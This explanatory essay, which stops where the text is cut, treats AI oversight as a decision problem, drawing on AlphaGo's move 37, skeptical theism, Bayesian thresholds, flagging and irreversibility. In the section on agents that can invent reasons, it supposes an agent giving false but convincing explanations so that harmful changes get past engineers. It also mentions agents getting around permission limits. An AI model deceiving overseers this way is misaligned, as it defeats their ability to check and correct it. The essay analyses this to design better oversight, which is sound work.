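# Stopping unexplained AI actions without assuming they lack good reasons

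## Why failing to see a reason is weak evidence that there is none

Human oversight of an AI system means that someone other than the system, whether a person, a team or an automated checker, has the authority to stop or question what it does. Oversight is easiest when the overseer understands the job at least as well as the system does. It becomes harder when there is a capability gap, a difference in knowledge and skill between the two, because a more capable system will sometimes do things that look pointless or wrong but are right, as well as things that are actually wrong. An action is *unexplained* when the overseer has looked for a good reason behind it and found none, which can happen with either kind.

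### Move 37

The best-known unexplained action that turned out well comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo won four games to one. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line, pressing diagonally on one of Lee's. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move "really took me by surprise". In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, recalls that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

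The way AlphaGo chose its moves partly explains why move 37 was surprising. The program had learned from human experts' games which moves are plausible, and according to DeepMind data that Google published after the match, a human had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. AlphaGo's search, which works through possible continuations, then ranked the move above more ordinary ones. Hassabis has an obvious interest in this story, but an outside check supports it. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reviews the game with KataGo, a later Go engine, which makes one other exchange first and then plays the same move.

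AlphaGo also played bad moves. In game four, Lee played a startling move 78, AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79, and Lee won. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond reviewed the game and became convinced that Lee's move didn't work, while senior people at DeepMind were still trying to understand why their program had gone wrong. AlphaGo's move 48 in game five also looked like a mistake, but according to Google's account it might have been a good new idea, and AlphaGo won that game.

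If a panel of professionals could have vetoed any AlphaGo move that looked to them like a blunder, they might well have vetoed move 37, one of its best ideas. They might also have stopped it from making a mistake at move 79. It is hard to say what effect a veto of move 48 would have had.

### The noseeum inference

The panel would have been relying on a particular step of reasoning: "I can see no good reason for this, so there probably is none." Philosophers of religion have argued over that step for more than forty years. The modern debate began with a 1979 paper by William Rowe, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* sets out roughly as follows:

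1. Some intense suffering is such that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented it without giving up a greater good or letting in something just as bad.
2. An all-knowing and wholly good being would prevent any suffering of that kind.
3. So there is no being who is all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good.

Most of Rowe's critics dispute the first premise. Rowe supported it with the case of a fawn that is trapped and burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for days before it dies. He argued that no good we know of would justify an all-powerful being in allowing this, because either the being could get the good without the fawn's suffering, or the good doesn't outweigh the suffering. He counted as known any good that people can conceive of, such as eternal bliss, whether or not it ever comes about. Since no good we know of would justify the suffering, he inferred that probably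 no good at all would. He claimed to have rational grounds for this conclusion, but not proof.

Stephen Wykstra, Rowe's best-known critic, later named this step the *noseeum inference*, after a biting insect too small to see. (Many readers attribute this inference to Rowe, but Wielenberg (2025), in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, cautions that this may not be the best reading of him.) An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* explains the name with the example of a campsite. A camper who looks around and sees no grizzly bear has good evidence that there is no bear, but seeing no tiny bugs is almost no evidence that there are none.

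*The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering* (Wykstra, 1984) sets out the general condition behind the contrast and calls it CORNEA, for "Condition Of ReasoNable Epistemic Access". A person may claim "it appears that p" only if she can reasonably believe that, given her faculties and how she has used them, things would probably look different to her if p were false. So claiming "it appears that there is no reason" requires some grounds for thinking that a reason, if there were one, would probably be visible. Wykstra's word, in the passage quoted in *Evidential Arguments from Evil*, is "seeable". The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an everyday example. A doctor drops a needle, looks it over and announces that it is free of bacteria and viruses. Looking at the needle doesn't justify his belief, because a contaminated needle would look the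 same.

An observer who understands much less than an agent may be unable to see the agent's reasons. Wykstra compared the gap between divine and human wisdom to the gap between an adult and a one-month-old infant. Wielenberg adds that an infant might grasp that her parent wants her to be healthy and still have no idea why the parent subjects her to a painful vaccination. Similarly, a chess novice knows that a grandmaster is trying to win but may not see how a particular move helps. An overseer may likewise know exactly what task an AI system has and be unable to see how one step serves it.

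Michael Bergmann raised a further difficulty in the religious debate. The reasons a person can think of are not a random sample of the reasons there are, so they may not be representative. A gardener who has only grown habaneros shouldn't generalise from them to all hot peppers. Similarly, an overseer's list of possible justifications comes from the overseer's own training and experience, and a more capable system is likely to differ in those respects.

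### How weak the evidence is

Failing to see a reason is still some evidence that there is none, although some philosophers have denied this in the case of suffering. Bergmann holds that no particular probability even seems to be the right one. Wykstra took a similar line in 1984, but later called his claim "reckless" and granted that suffering "tilts" the evidence towards atheism, though not far enough to justify believing it. His later position is the better model for AI oversight. Unlike Rowe and Wykstra, an overseer has a record of past actions whose results people can check, and can use it to estimate how often good actions look pointless.

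The estimate matters because of how evidence works in general. To keep things simple, suppose that every action is either good or harmful. Then Bayes' rule gives:

odds of harm after seeing no reason = odds of harm before × (chance that a harmful action looks pointless ÷ chance that a good action looks pointless)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the overseer learns. If the ratio is 1, the overseer learns nothing. Rowe argued that in his case the numerator is 1, because if there is no God, nothing justifies God in permitting anything. The ratio then depends only on the denominator. Rowe put the denominator below 0.5, which more than doubles the odds against theism, and his opponents replied that he had no way to show it was so low.

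The figures below are invented to illustrate the effect of a capability gap. In this example, 1 action in 100 is harmful, and a harmful action looks pointless 90% of the time.

| Chance that a good action looks pointless | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm after seeing no reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 15% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 4.3% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 85% | 1.06 | 1.1% |

As the gap widens, the overseer fails to see the reasons for more of the system's good actions, and the ratio falls towards one. In the bottom row, an overseer who has looked hard and found no reason raises the estimated chance of harm only from 1% to 1.1%. A capable system might also do harm in ways that look sensible, which would lower the 90% and make failing to see a reason even weaker evidence of harm.

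Wykstra and Timothy Perrine later restated CORNEA in these terms, partly because the original wording seemed to rule out ordinary induction. For example, if a day-care centre reports that a child has slept at every nap time for three months, it's reasonable to infer that she will sleep today, even though the past reports would be the same if she didn't. In the new version, evidence can be enough to bring someone to a belief only if the chance of having that evidence, were the belief false, is below 0.5. The top two rows of the table pass this test. Even in those rows, the action is probably fine, because harmful actions were rare to begin with.

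Repeated unexplained actions usually add less evidence than their number suggests, because they aren't independent. If they were, ten of them with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds that the system is up to no good by about 58, raising a 1% suspicion to 37%. But if the overseer doesn't understand the field, that one fact accounts for all ten. Perrine and Wykstra make the point with sunrises. The first sunrise counts against a version of heliocentrism on which the earth always keeps the same face to the sun, but later sunrises add nothing, because the surviving versions, with a spinning earth, already predict them. An overseer likewise learns from the first few unexplained actions that the system's reasons are hard to follow, and learns little more from the fiftieth.

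Failing to see a reason for an action is fairly strong evidence that there is none when the overseer knows the domain well enough to rarely miss a good reason. It is stronger evidence for simple actions, which have few effects and few ways to be useful, than for one step in a long plan. Daniel Howard-Snyder made a similar argument about suffering. He argued that if the evils of the world belong to some larger good, that good must be extremely complex, and it would not be surprising if people couldn't understand it.

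How often the overseer has come to understand such actions later also matters. Suppose that engineers have nearly always worked out within a day why a system made a puzzling change to their code. Good changes often puzzle them at first, so initial puzzlement is weak evidence that a change lacks a good reason, but it becomes considerably stronger evidence if it lasts a week. The same record also supports trusting the system, because the changes they came to understand were good ones. Wielenberg notes that if people could explain every evil except the fawn's suffering, it would be reasonable to assume a good reason for the fawn's as well. An overseer therefore has to consider both that a good record makes a lone unexplained action more suspicious and that it makes the system more trustworthy.

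### Belief and action

How likely the system is to have a good reason is a separate question from what to do about its action. In the needle example, the doctor isn't entitled to believe that the needle is clean, and he has no particular grounds for believing that it is contaminated. He should still throw it away, whatever he can tell by looking at it, because a new needle costs very little and an infection may do great harm.

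An overseer can therefore accept everything Wykstra says about hidden reasons and still step in. Some critics think that this kind of humility leads to moral paralysis, in which people never have grounds to prevent an apparent evil, but that objection is about deciding and needs its own answer. The overseer also has more than two choices. Take an AI agent that maintains a company's servers and is about to delete a folder, for no reason that the engineer on duty can see. The engineer can:

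- **permit** the deletion;
- **ask** the agent for its reason;
- **flag** the deletion, which means marking it for closer examination, with or without pausing it;
- **delay** it for a set time while someone finds out more;
- **halt** it, by preventing it or by stopping it while it runs.

Asking an AI agent for its reasons can change the evidence as well as the outcome. Rowe and Bruce Russell used Wykstra's infant analogy against him by arguing that a loving parent who could make a suffering child understand would do so, and that silence from such a parent would be strange. Similarly, if an agent can usually explain itself but can't explain a deletion, the engineer has more reason for suspicion than the deletion alone provided. A fluent answer is weaker evidence of a good reason if the agent has misled people before. Wielenberg argues that when a speaker has a record of deception and reasons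 that are mostly beyond our understanding, we can no longer gain knowledge from what the speaker tells us.

An overseer can err by letting a harmful action through (a *missed harm*) or by halting or flagging a good one (a *false alarm*). A fire warden faces the same two risks. When an alarm sounds in an office block and she sees no smoke, she may think it quite likely that the cause is burnt toast, but she sends everyone outside anyway. A needless evacuation takes twenty minutes from a few hundred people, whereas some of them might die if they stayed at their desks during a fire. This difference justifies evacuating even when the probability of fire is well below one half. The same comparison determines the *intervention threshold*, the probability of harm above which halting an AI system's action has the better expected result.

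The evacuation still takes twenty minutes of the tenants' time. The equivalent for an AI system is the *capability cost* of an oversight policy, which is the useful work, speed or quality that people lose because of it. One evacuation a year takes little time. If the alarm went off whenever someone made toast, the tenants would get very little done, and some would soon start ignoring it.

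## When a costly missed harm justifies halting a probably good action

The fire warden's decision depends on how likely a fire is, how bad it would be to miss one, and how much a needless evacuation costs. An overseer can combine the same three quantities in a formula. Let *p* be the probability that an AI system's action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and *G* the value lost if the overseer halts a good one. Permitting the action has an expected loss of *pL*. Halting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*G*, because a halt costs something only when the action was good. So halting is better when

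*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*

Adding *pG* to both sides gives *p*(*G* + *L*) > *G*, which makes the intervention threshold

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

Doctors have long had an equivalent formula for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The two formulas match if halting replaces treatment, *L*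 replaces *B*, and *G* replaces *H*.

In the medical version, the probability of disease and the value of each outcome have to be independent to avoid double counting. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that they often aren't, because doctors define some diseases by the events that treatment is supposed to prevent. An overseer could make a similar mistake by reducing *L* because the harm may never happen. The probability *p* already covers that possibility, so *L* should be the full loss if the action turns out to be harmful.

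### Evidence and the cost of error

The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the best-known general argument for basing the amount of evidence required on the stakes, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No scientific hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner argued that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. People would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

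Rudner acknowledged that others had made similar points before him. One was Abraham Wald, the mathematician who founded statistical decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions when the evidence is uncertain and some mistakes are worse than others. The threshold formula is one of the simplest results in that field. Philosophers now call Rudner's version the argument from inductive risk.

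Some of Rudner's opponents objected that a scientist only has to report how probable a hypothesis is and can let others decide whether that is probable enough. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability, so the same question arises about that hypothesis. Philosophers still disagree about whether his reply works. The objection is less helpful to an overseer, because an AI system's action either goes ahead or doesn't. Even if a monitoring program outputs only a probability of harm, someone has to choose the probability at which to stop the action.

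That choice involves a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody states it. A policy of halting only when harm is more likely than not is right only if a missed harm is no worse than a false alarm. Rudner thought that scientists who make such judgements "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly" leave part of their method out of control. Overseers can avoid this by writing down their estimates of *L* and *G* so that other people can dispute them.

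### Halting at 93% confidence

Suppose the agent that maintains a company's servers proposes 1,000 changes, of which 50 (5%) are harmful. The engineers who oversee it see no good reason for 45 of the 50 harmful changes (90%) and 570 of the 950 good ones (60%). A good change saves 4 hours of work, and a harmful one takes 100 hours to repair. With these illustrative figures, the threshold is 4/104, or 3.8%.

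An unexplained change has a 7.3% chance of being harmful (45 of 615), compared with 1.3% for an explained change (5 of 385). The threshold for halting lies between the two, so the engineers should halt the unexplained changes and permit the explained ones.

| Policy | Good changes stopped | Harmful changes let through | Net hours saved per proposed change | Gain over permitting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
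| Permit everything | 0 | 50 | −1.20 | – |
| Halt only unexplained changes | 570 | 5 | 1.02 | 2.22 |
| Halt everything | 950 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |

When the engineers halt an unexplained change, they are still about 93% confident that it is good. They stop nearly 13 good changes for every harmful one, and they are right to do so because the loss from one harmful change is 25 times the gain from a good one. Without this policy, the company would do better to switch the agent off.

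The policy also discards 60% of the agent's useful work, or 2.28 hours per proposed change. An engineer who looked only at the halted changes would find that the great majority had been fine, and might reasonably ask why the company was so cautious. The caution is justified only because a harmful change takes 100 hours to repair. If it took 40 hours, the threshold for halting would be 9.1%, and the engineers should permit the unexplained changes too.

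Whether halting is worthwhile also depends on how much of the loss it prevents. The medical model includes the effectiveness of the treatment, and an overseer should likewise include the effectiveness of a halt. If the engineers usually stop a harmful change only after half the damage is done, a halt saves 50 hours instead of 100, and the threshold rises to 4/54, or 7.4%. That is just above the 7.3% chance that an unexplained change is harmful, so halting is no longer worthwhile.

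### A wider capability gap

Suppose the company now replaces the agent with a more capable one whose reasons are harder to follow. As before, 5% of its proposed changes are harmful and 90% of those look pointless, but now 89% of the good ones do too. An unexplained change now has a 5.1% chance of being harmful. This is above the 3.8% threshold, so halting unexplained changes is still better than permitting everything. But this policy also stops 89% of the good changes, and its gain falls from 2.22 hours per change to 1.12, less than the 1.20 the company would gain by halting everything.

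An overseer could do better by halting the explained changes as well, because an explanation no longer provides much reassurance. Of the 1,000 changes, only about 110 have a reason that the engineers can see, and 5 of those are harmful. Their chance of harm is therefore 4.6%, which is also above the threshold. With these figures, halting everything becomes the better policy once more than about 87% of good changes look pointless.

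Signal detection theory offers a useful way to describe what has gone wrong. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s, from statistical decision theory, to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present. It separates how well an observer can tell signal from noise (discriminability) from how readily the observer says "yes" (bias). Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best rule for saying "yes", which in the terms used here is:

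halt when the likelihood ratio ≥ (probability of a good action ÷ probability of a harmful one) × (*G* ÷ *L*)

The likelihood ratio is the one from Bayes' rule, and the right-hand side is 19 × 0.04, or 0.76, for both agents. For the first agent, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 for an unexplained change (90% ÷ 60%) and 0.25 for an explained one (10% ÷ 40%), so only the ratio for unexplained changes exceeds 0.76. For the more capable agent, the ratios are 1.01 and 0.91. Both exceed 0.76, so the engineers should treat the two kinds of change alike.

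The capability gap has made it harder for the engineers to tell harmful changes from good ones, and adjusting how readily they halt changes doesn't make it easier. Halting more readily reduces missed harms but causes more false alarms, while halting less readily does the reverse.

The best of the three policies depends on the ratio of *L* to *G*. With the first agent, the engineers should halt only unexplained changes when the loss from a harmful change is about 13 to 76 times the gain from a good one. With the second, that range narrows to about 19 to 21 times. Below the range they should permit everything, and above it they should halt everything. If harmful and good changes looked pointless equally often, there would be no such range. Only the stakes and the overall rate of harm could then justify a halt, and they would equally justify halting a change whose purpose seemed obvious.

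*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar all-or-nothing result for the share of an agent's actions that people should review. If the expected harm from an unreviewed action is constant, they should review every action when that harm exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise none. But partial review can be best if errors spread through later unreviewed actions. Harm per action then rises with the agent's autonomy, so it may be worth reviewing some actions even when the harm from a single one is below the cost of a review.

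Overseers may also be bad at judging these thresholds by feel. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners, who rarely see a bomb but would cause a disaster by missing one. The rarity of bombs is a reason to require strong evidence before stopping a bag, but the harm from missing one is a reason to act on weak evidence. According to Landy, research suggests that people are bad at striking this balance when one possibility is rare. Harmful AI actions are probably also rare in most ordinary uses, which is a good reason to calculate the threshold.

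### When an agent can invent reasons

The overall probability of harm is the average of the probabilities for explained and unexplained changes, weighted by how common each kind is. For the first agent, 61.5% of 7.3% plus 38.5% of 1.3% is 5%. If explained changes were as likely to be harmful as the average change, unexplained ones would be too. So the absence of a good reason gives an overseer grounds for more worry only if a good reason would have reassured them.

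This becomes a problem if the agent can come up with convincing reasons that aren't its real ones. Suppose the first agent does this for half of the changes that would otherwise have looked pointless, whether good or harmful. Each remaining unexplained change still has a 7.3% chance of being harmful. But the chance for each explained change rises from 1.3% to 4.0%, because many of the explained changes now have invented reasons. That is above the threshold, so the engineers should halt those too.

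The agent might instead invent reasons only for harmful changes, perhaps to protect an aim of its own. If it succeeded with half of the harmful changes that would otherwise have looked pointless, 6.7% of explained changes would be harmful, compared with 3.8% of unexplained ones, which is just under the threshold. The engineers' policy would then be worse than no policy, because it would halt the safer changes and permit the more dangerous ones.

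A reason is good evidence for an action if it would be hard to give for a harmful one. An engineer can check an agent's claim that a folder is an exact copy of another by comparing the two, but may have no way to check its claim that deleting the folder will simplify a future migration. Overseers should therefore count an action as explained only if they have checked the explanation, or if they know from past cases that explanations of that kind are rarely false. More good actions will then count as unexplained, which makes the agent less useful, but this rule prevents it from getting harmful changes through just by being persuasive.

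Even an honest warning is useful only if the overseer has reason to treat it as informative. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item from a high shelf. A safe grab gains 430 points and a hazardous one loses 840, so the operator should halt the robot if the chance of a hazard exceeds 430/1,270, or about 34%. She puts the chance at 30% and lets the robot continue, but its sensors have detected that the shelf is about to collapse. If she knew that the robot asks for oversight only when it has found a hazard, a request would make her halt the grab. If she treats the request as uninformative, her estimate stays at 30%, she lets the grab continue, and the shelf collapses. The robot in Tong's model wants the same outcome as the operator. An agent with different aims might not report a hazard,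 so its silence would be much less reassuring.

### A lower threshold for flagging

Halting a good action loses all of its value. Flagging an action, or asking the agent about it, usually loses less and may reveal whether the action is good or harmful. The overseer should therefore be willing to flag or ask at a lower probability of harm than would justify halting.

Suppose that the engineers can pause an action and send it to a specialist, at a cost *F*, and that the specialist always gives the right answer. Flagging an action costs *F* whether or not it is harmful, and permitting it has an expected loss of *pL*. So flagging is better than permitting when

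*p* > *F* / *L*

Halting a change has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*G*, which is less than *F* only when *p* is greater than 1 − *F*/*G*. If the specialist's review takes 2 hours, the engineers should permit a change when the probability of harm is below 2%, flag it between 2% and 50%, and halt it without a review above 50%. So they should flag the first agent's unexplained changes, at 7.3%, and permit the explained ones, at 1.3%. This saves an average of 3.27 hours per change compared with permitting everything, whereas halting the unexplained changes saves 2.22. Flagging also lets all the good changes eventually go ahead.

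This scheme has the same structure as a method doctors use to decide whether to order a test. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets out two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor gives no treatment below the lower threshold and treats without further testing above the higher one. Between them, the doctor orders the test and bases treatment on the result. The thresholds depend partly on how reliable and risky the test is.

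The overseer's reliability matters a great deal too. Suppose the specialist catches only 70% of the harmful changes and wrongly stops 10% of the good ones. Flagging is then the best option only when the probability of harm is between 3.4% and 4.8%, and the engineers should go back to halting the first agent's unexplained changes outright. Even a specialist who never stopped a good change would have to catch at least 77% of the harmful ones for flagging to be better than halting. This is a serious problem when the capability gap is wide, because the specialist may understand the agent no better than the engineers do. A second review by someone with the same blind spots takes effort and adds very little information. Trying the change on a copy of the servers would probably be more useful, since the engineers could see what it does without understanding the reason for it.

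*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) builds this kind of reasoning into an automatic check on an AI agent's actions. The check allows an action only if its expected loss is low enough and the probability of a serious loss is below a fixed limit. The decision to gather more information first is separate and depends on whether that information is worth obtaining.

Each flag can also make the next one less useful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who become less reliable as more actions reach them. In that model, the best threshold for flagging depends on how much the system has already flagged. For the server agent, *F* would have to include the harmful changes that the specialist misses later in the day because they are tired. An overseer who ignores this will set the threshold too low and flag too much.

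An agent can also decide for itself when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent with accurate estimates of its own reliability should hand a decision to a person whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of an error. This is the *F*/*L* threshold again, assuming the person is right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tested how eight language models behave. Each model predicted a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan, after learning how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or hand the case to a person. For each model, they estimated the accuracy at which it would hand over half of its cases. That accuracy ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so those two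 would probably hand over most cases even if they were always right. The differences didn't follow model size or developer.

Models can get better at deciding when to ask a person for help. If an error is four times as bad as taking up a person's time, a model should hand over any case in which it is less than 75% likely to be right. GPT-5-mini made the correct choice 64.7% of the time at first, and 87.1% of the time when the researchers told it this ratio and let it reason for longer. Training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work through the calculation step by step made its choices almost perfect, but only when it had a figure for its accuracy. Without one, it made up its own estimates and its score fell to about 84%. The agents that most need overseeing will usually be doing work for which nobody has such a figure, so an overseer shouldn't assume that an agent will ask for help at the right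 time.

### Losses without a limit

As *L* grows, the threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*) approaches zero. If a missed harm could be a trillion times worse than a false alarm, the overseer should halt any action with more than about a one in a trillion chance of causing it. Nobody can be that confident that an ordinary action is safe. Deleting a folder might contribute to a disaster in some way nobody has thought of. If there is no limit to how bad the disaster could be, an overseer who follows the rule must halt everything. Flagging doesn't help, because *F*/*L* also approaches zero.

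Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is only 1 in 10 quadrillion. But that still gives an expected 100 happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, so Pascal hands it over. The mugger's argument works with any finite benefit large enough to make up for Pascal's doubts.

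This result is hard to avoid without accepting something else that seems wrong. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work, and keeps repeating the offer. Each swap looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

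Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is *reckless*, which means that it recommends giving up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one.
- It is *timid*, which means that it sometimes permits turning down an arbitrarily large increase in a benefit in order to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability.
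- It implies that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

They note that the same choice arises for losses. A person who is reckless about losses would accept many years of suffering for certain in order to avoid a tiny chance of sufficiently many more. Similarly, an overseer who applies the threshold formula with no limit on *L* would give up all of an AI system's useful work to avoid a sufficiently bad outcome, however improbable.

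One remedy is to limit how bad the overseer can rate any outcome. If the overseer calculates expected losses in the usual way, only such a limit prevents recklessness. But once a disaster is bad enough, making it worse barely changes its rating. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to accept for losses, since an additional year of suffering doesn't seem less bad just because many came before it.

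The overseer could instead ignore any probability below some cut-off. People seem to do something similar in everyday life. In *Summary*, a short account of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, Francis points out that it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. But an AI system may take very many actions. If each of a million independent actions has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is about 63%. An overseer who uses a cut-off should therefore apply it to the combined risk of everything the system will do over its lifetime, rather than to each action separately.

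Robin Hanson, an economist, proposed a *leverage penalty*, which makes a claim less probable in proportion to how much influence it would give the person hearing it. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* reports Yudkowsky's objection that the penalty could rule out claims of great influence even when there is enough evidence to take them seriously. That is worrying for anyone overseeing a system that really does have a lot of influence, such as one that controls a power grid. Another reply is that halting an action also has a tiny chance of allowing a disaster that the action would have prevented. The two risks may balance, but only if the overseer has no more reason to expect one disaster than the other.

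For most AI systems, a more practical remedy is to limit the loss itself. An agent that works on a copy of the company's data, with no access to the internet or the backups, can do only limited damage, and the engineers can estimate *L* from the worst thing its permissions allow. They still have to consider the chance that it will get around those limits. Evidence about how often agents do so would give them a probability to use in the formula, whereas Pascal had no such evidence.

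The formula still works when *L* is large, provided there is evidence of how likely the harm is. If engineers know of a specific way an action could disable a hospital's power supply, and their tests suggest this would happen one time in a thousand, the formula will usually favor halting, as it should. The calculation becomes a Pascal's mugging when someone can always imagine a worse disaster and nobody has any evidence of how likely it is. The formula is then no longer useful, because it favors halting every action, including those the overseer fully understands.

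## Irreversible actions and the value of waiting

The threshold formula compares permitting an action with halting it, using only what the overseer knows now. Often the overseer can also delay the action, learn more and then decide. Delaying is most useful when the action is *irreversible*, meaning that its effects are impossible or prohibitively difficult to undo.

Suppose the server agent wants to delete a folder of old data. There is a 95% chance that the deletion saves 10 hours of work and a 5% chance that it destroys something the company needs, losing 100 hours of work. Deleting the folder now saves an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 hours. The 5% risk is below the intervention threshold of 10/110, about 9%, so an engineer who follows the formula will permit the deletion.

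Now suppose she can wait a day. The delay costs 1 hour, and there is an 80% chance that by tomorrow she will know for certain whether the company needs the folder. If she finds out, she permits the deletion only if it is harmless, which is worth 9.5 hours on average. If she doesn't, she is back where she started and permits it for an expected 4.5 hours. So

value of waiting = −1 + 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 7.5

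Waiting is better by 3 hours, even though the probability of harm is below the threshold for halting. If the chance of finding out is *q* instead of 0.8, waiting is worth 3.5 + 5*q* hours, which is more than 4.5 hours only when *q* is above 0.2. The 5 is the expected loss from a harmful deletion (*pL*), which she avoids if she finds out in time.

The decision changes if she can reverse a harm of the same size. Suppose the agent tries to change a setting, again with a 95% chance of saving 10 hours. If the change is a mistake, it wastes 10 hours a day for ten days, but the engineer can change the setting back as soon as she discovers the problem. As before, she has an 80% chance of discovering it after one day, and otherwise she never does. Permitting the change now is worth 9.5 − 0.05 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100), or 8.1 hours, which is more than the 7.5 she would get by waiting. So she should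 permit the setting change today and investigate afterwards, but hold back the deletion. Both mistakes are equally likely and waste 100 hours if nobody steps in, but if she discovers the problem tomorrow, she can still limit the damage only in the case of the setting, because the folder can't be recovered.

### The general result

Economists proved a general version of this while studying decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Henry showed that people who replace uncertain benefits with their expected values will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

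Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple model with two periods. Development is permanent, but if the decision-maker preserves the land in the first period, she can still develop it in the second, when she will know the benefits of each choice. Writing *B*₁ and *B*₂ for the benefits in the two periods and E for an expected value:

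value of preserving now = *B*₁(preserve) + E[max(*B*₂(preserve), *B*₂(develop))]

value of developing now = *B*₁(develop) + E[*B*₂(develop)]

Someone who relies on today's expectations assumes they will make the second choice using only what they know now, so they replace the last term of the first line with max(E[*B*₂(preserve)], E[*B*₂(develop)]). The average of the better outcomes is never lower than the better of the two averages (by Jensen's inequality), so this replacement can undervalue preserving but never overvalue it. It doesn't affect the value of developing now, which leaves no second choice to make.

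Economists call the size of this error the *quasi-option value*. For the folder it is 4 hours, because tomorrow's decision is worth 8.5 hours with a chance of learning and 4.5 without one. Quasi-option value is never negative, but delay isn't always right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, argue that the economist Freeman had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. If the engineer had only a 10% chance of finding out about the folder, the quasi-option value would be half an hour and waiting would still lose an hour. Arrow and Fisher wrote that some irreversible actions are worth taking.

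Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the same reasoning to business investment. In their model, as Fisher presents it, a firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever, but it can't recover the money it spends. The factory costs $1,000, a widget sells for $100 this year, and the price from next year will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now makes an expected profit of $100. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $295 in today's money, so the firm should wait even though building now looks profitable. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the corresponding rule, which is to invest only when deferring would cost more than the expected value of what the firm would learn. The same rule favors waiting in the folder example, where deferring loses 1 hour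 and the information is worth 4 hours.

The simplest proofs of the irreversibility effect cover all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to permit a single action. For other choices, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

The value of waiting varies a lot. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. It also describes a survey by Corrigan and colleagues on improving the water in an Iowa lake. Respondents valued the chance to learn for a year at more than 75% of what they would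 pay for the improvement, although the survey covered only 158 people. An overseer probably shouldn't assume that the value of waiting is large without estimating it.

### What an overseer can learn by waiting

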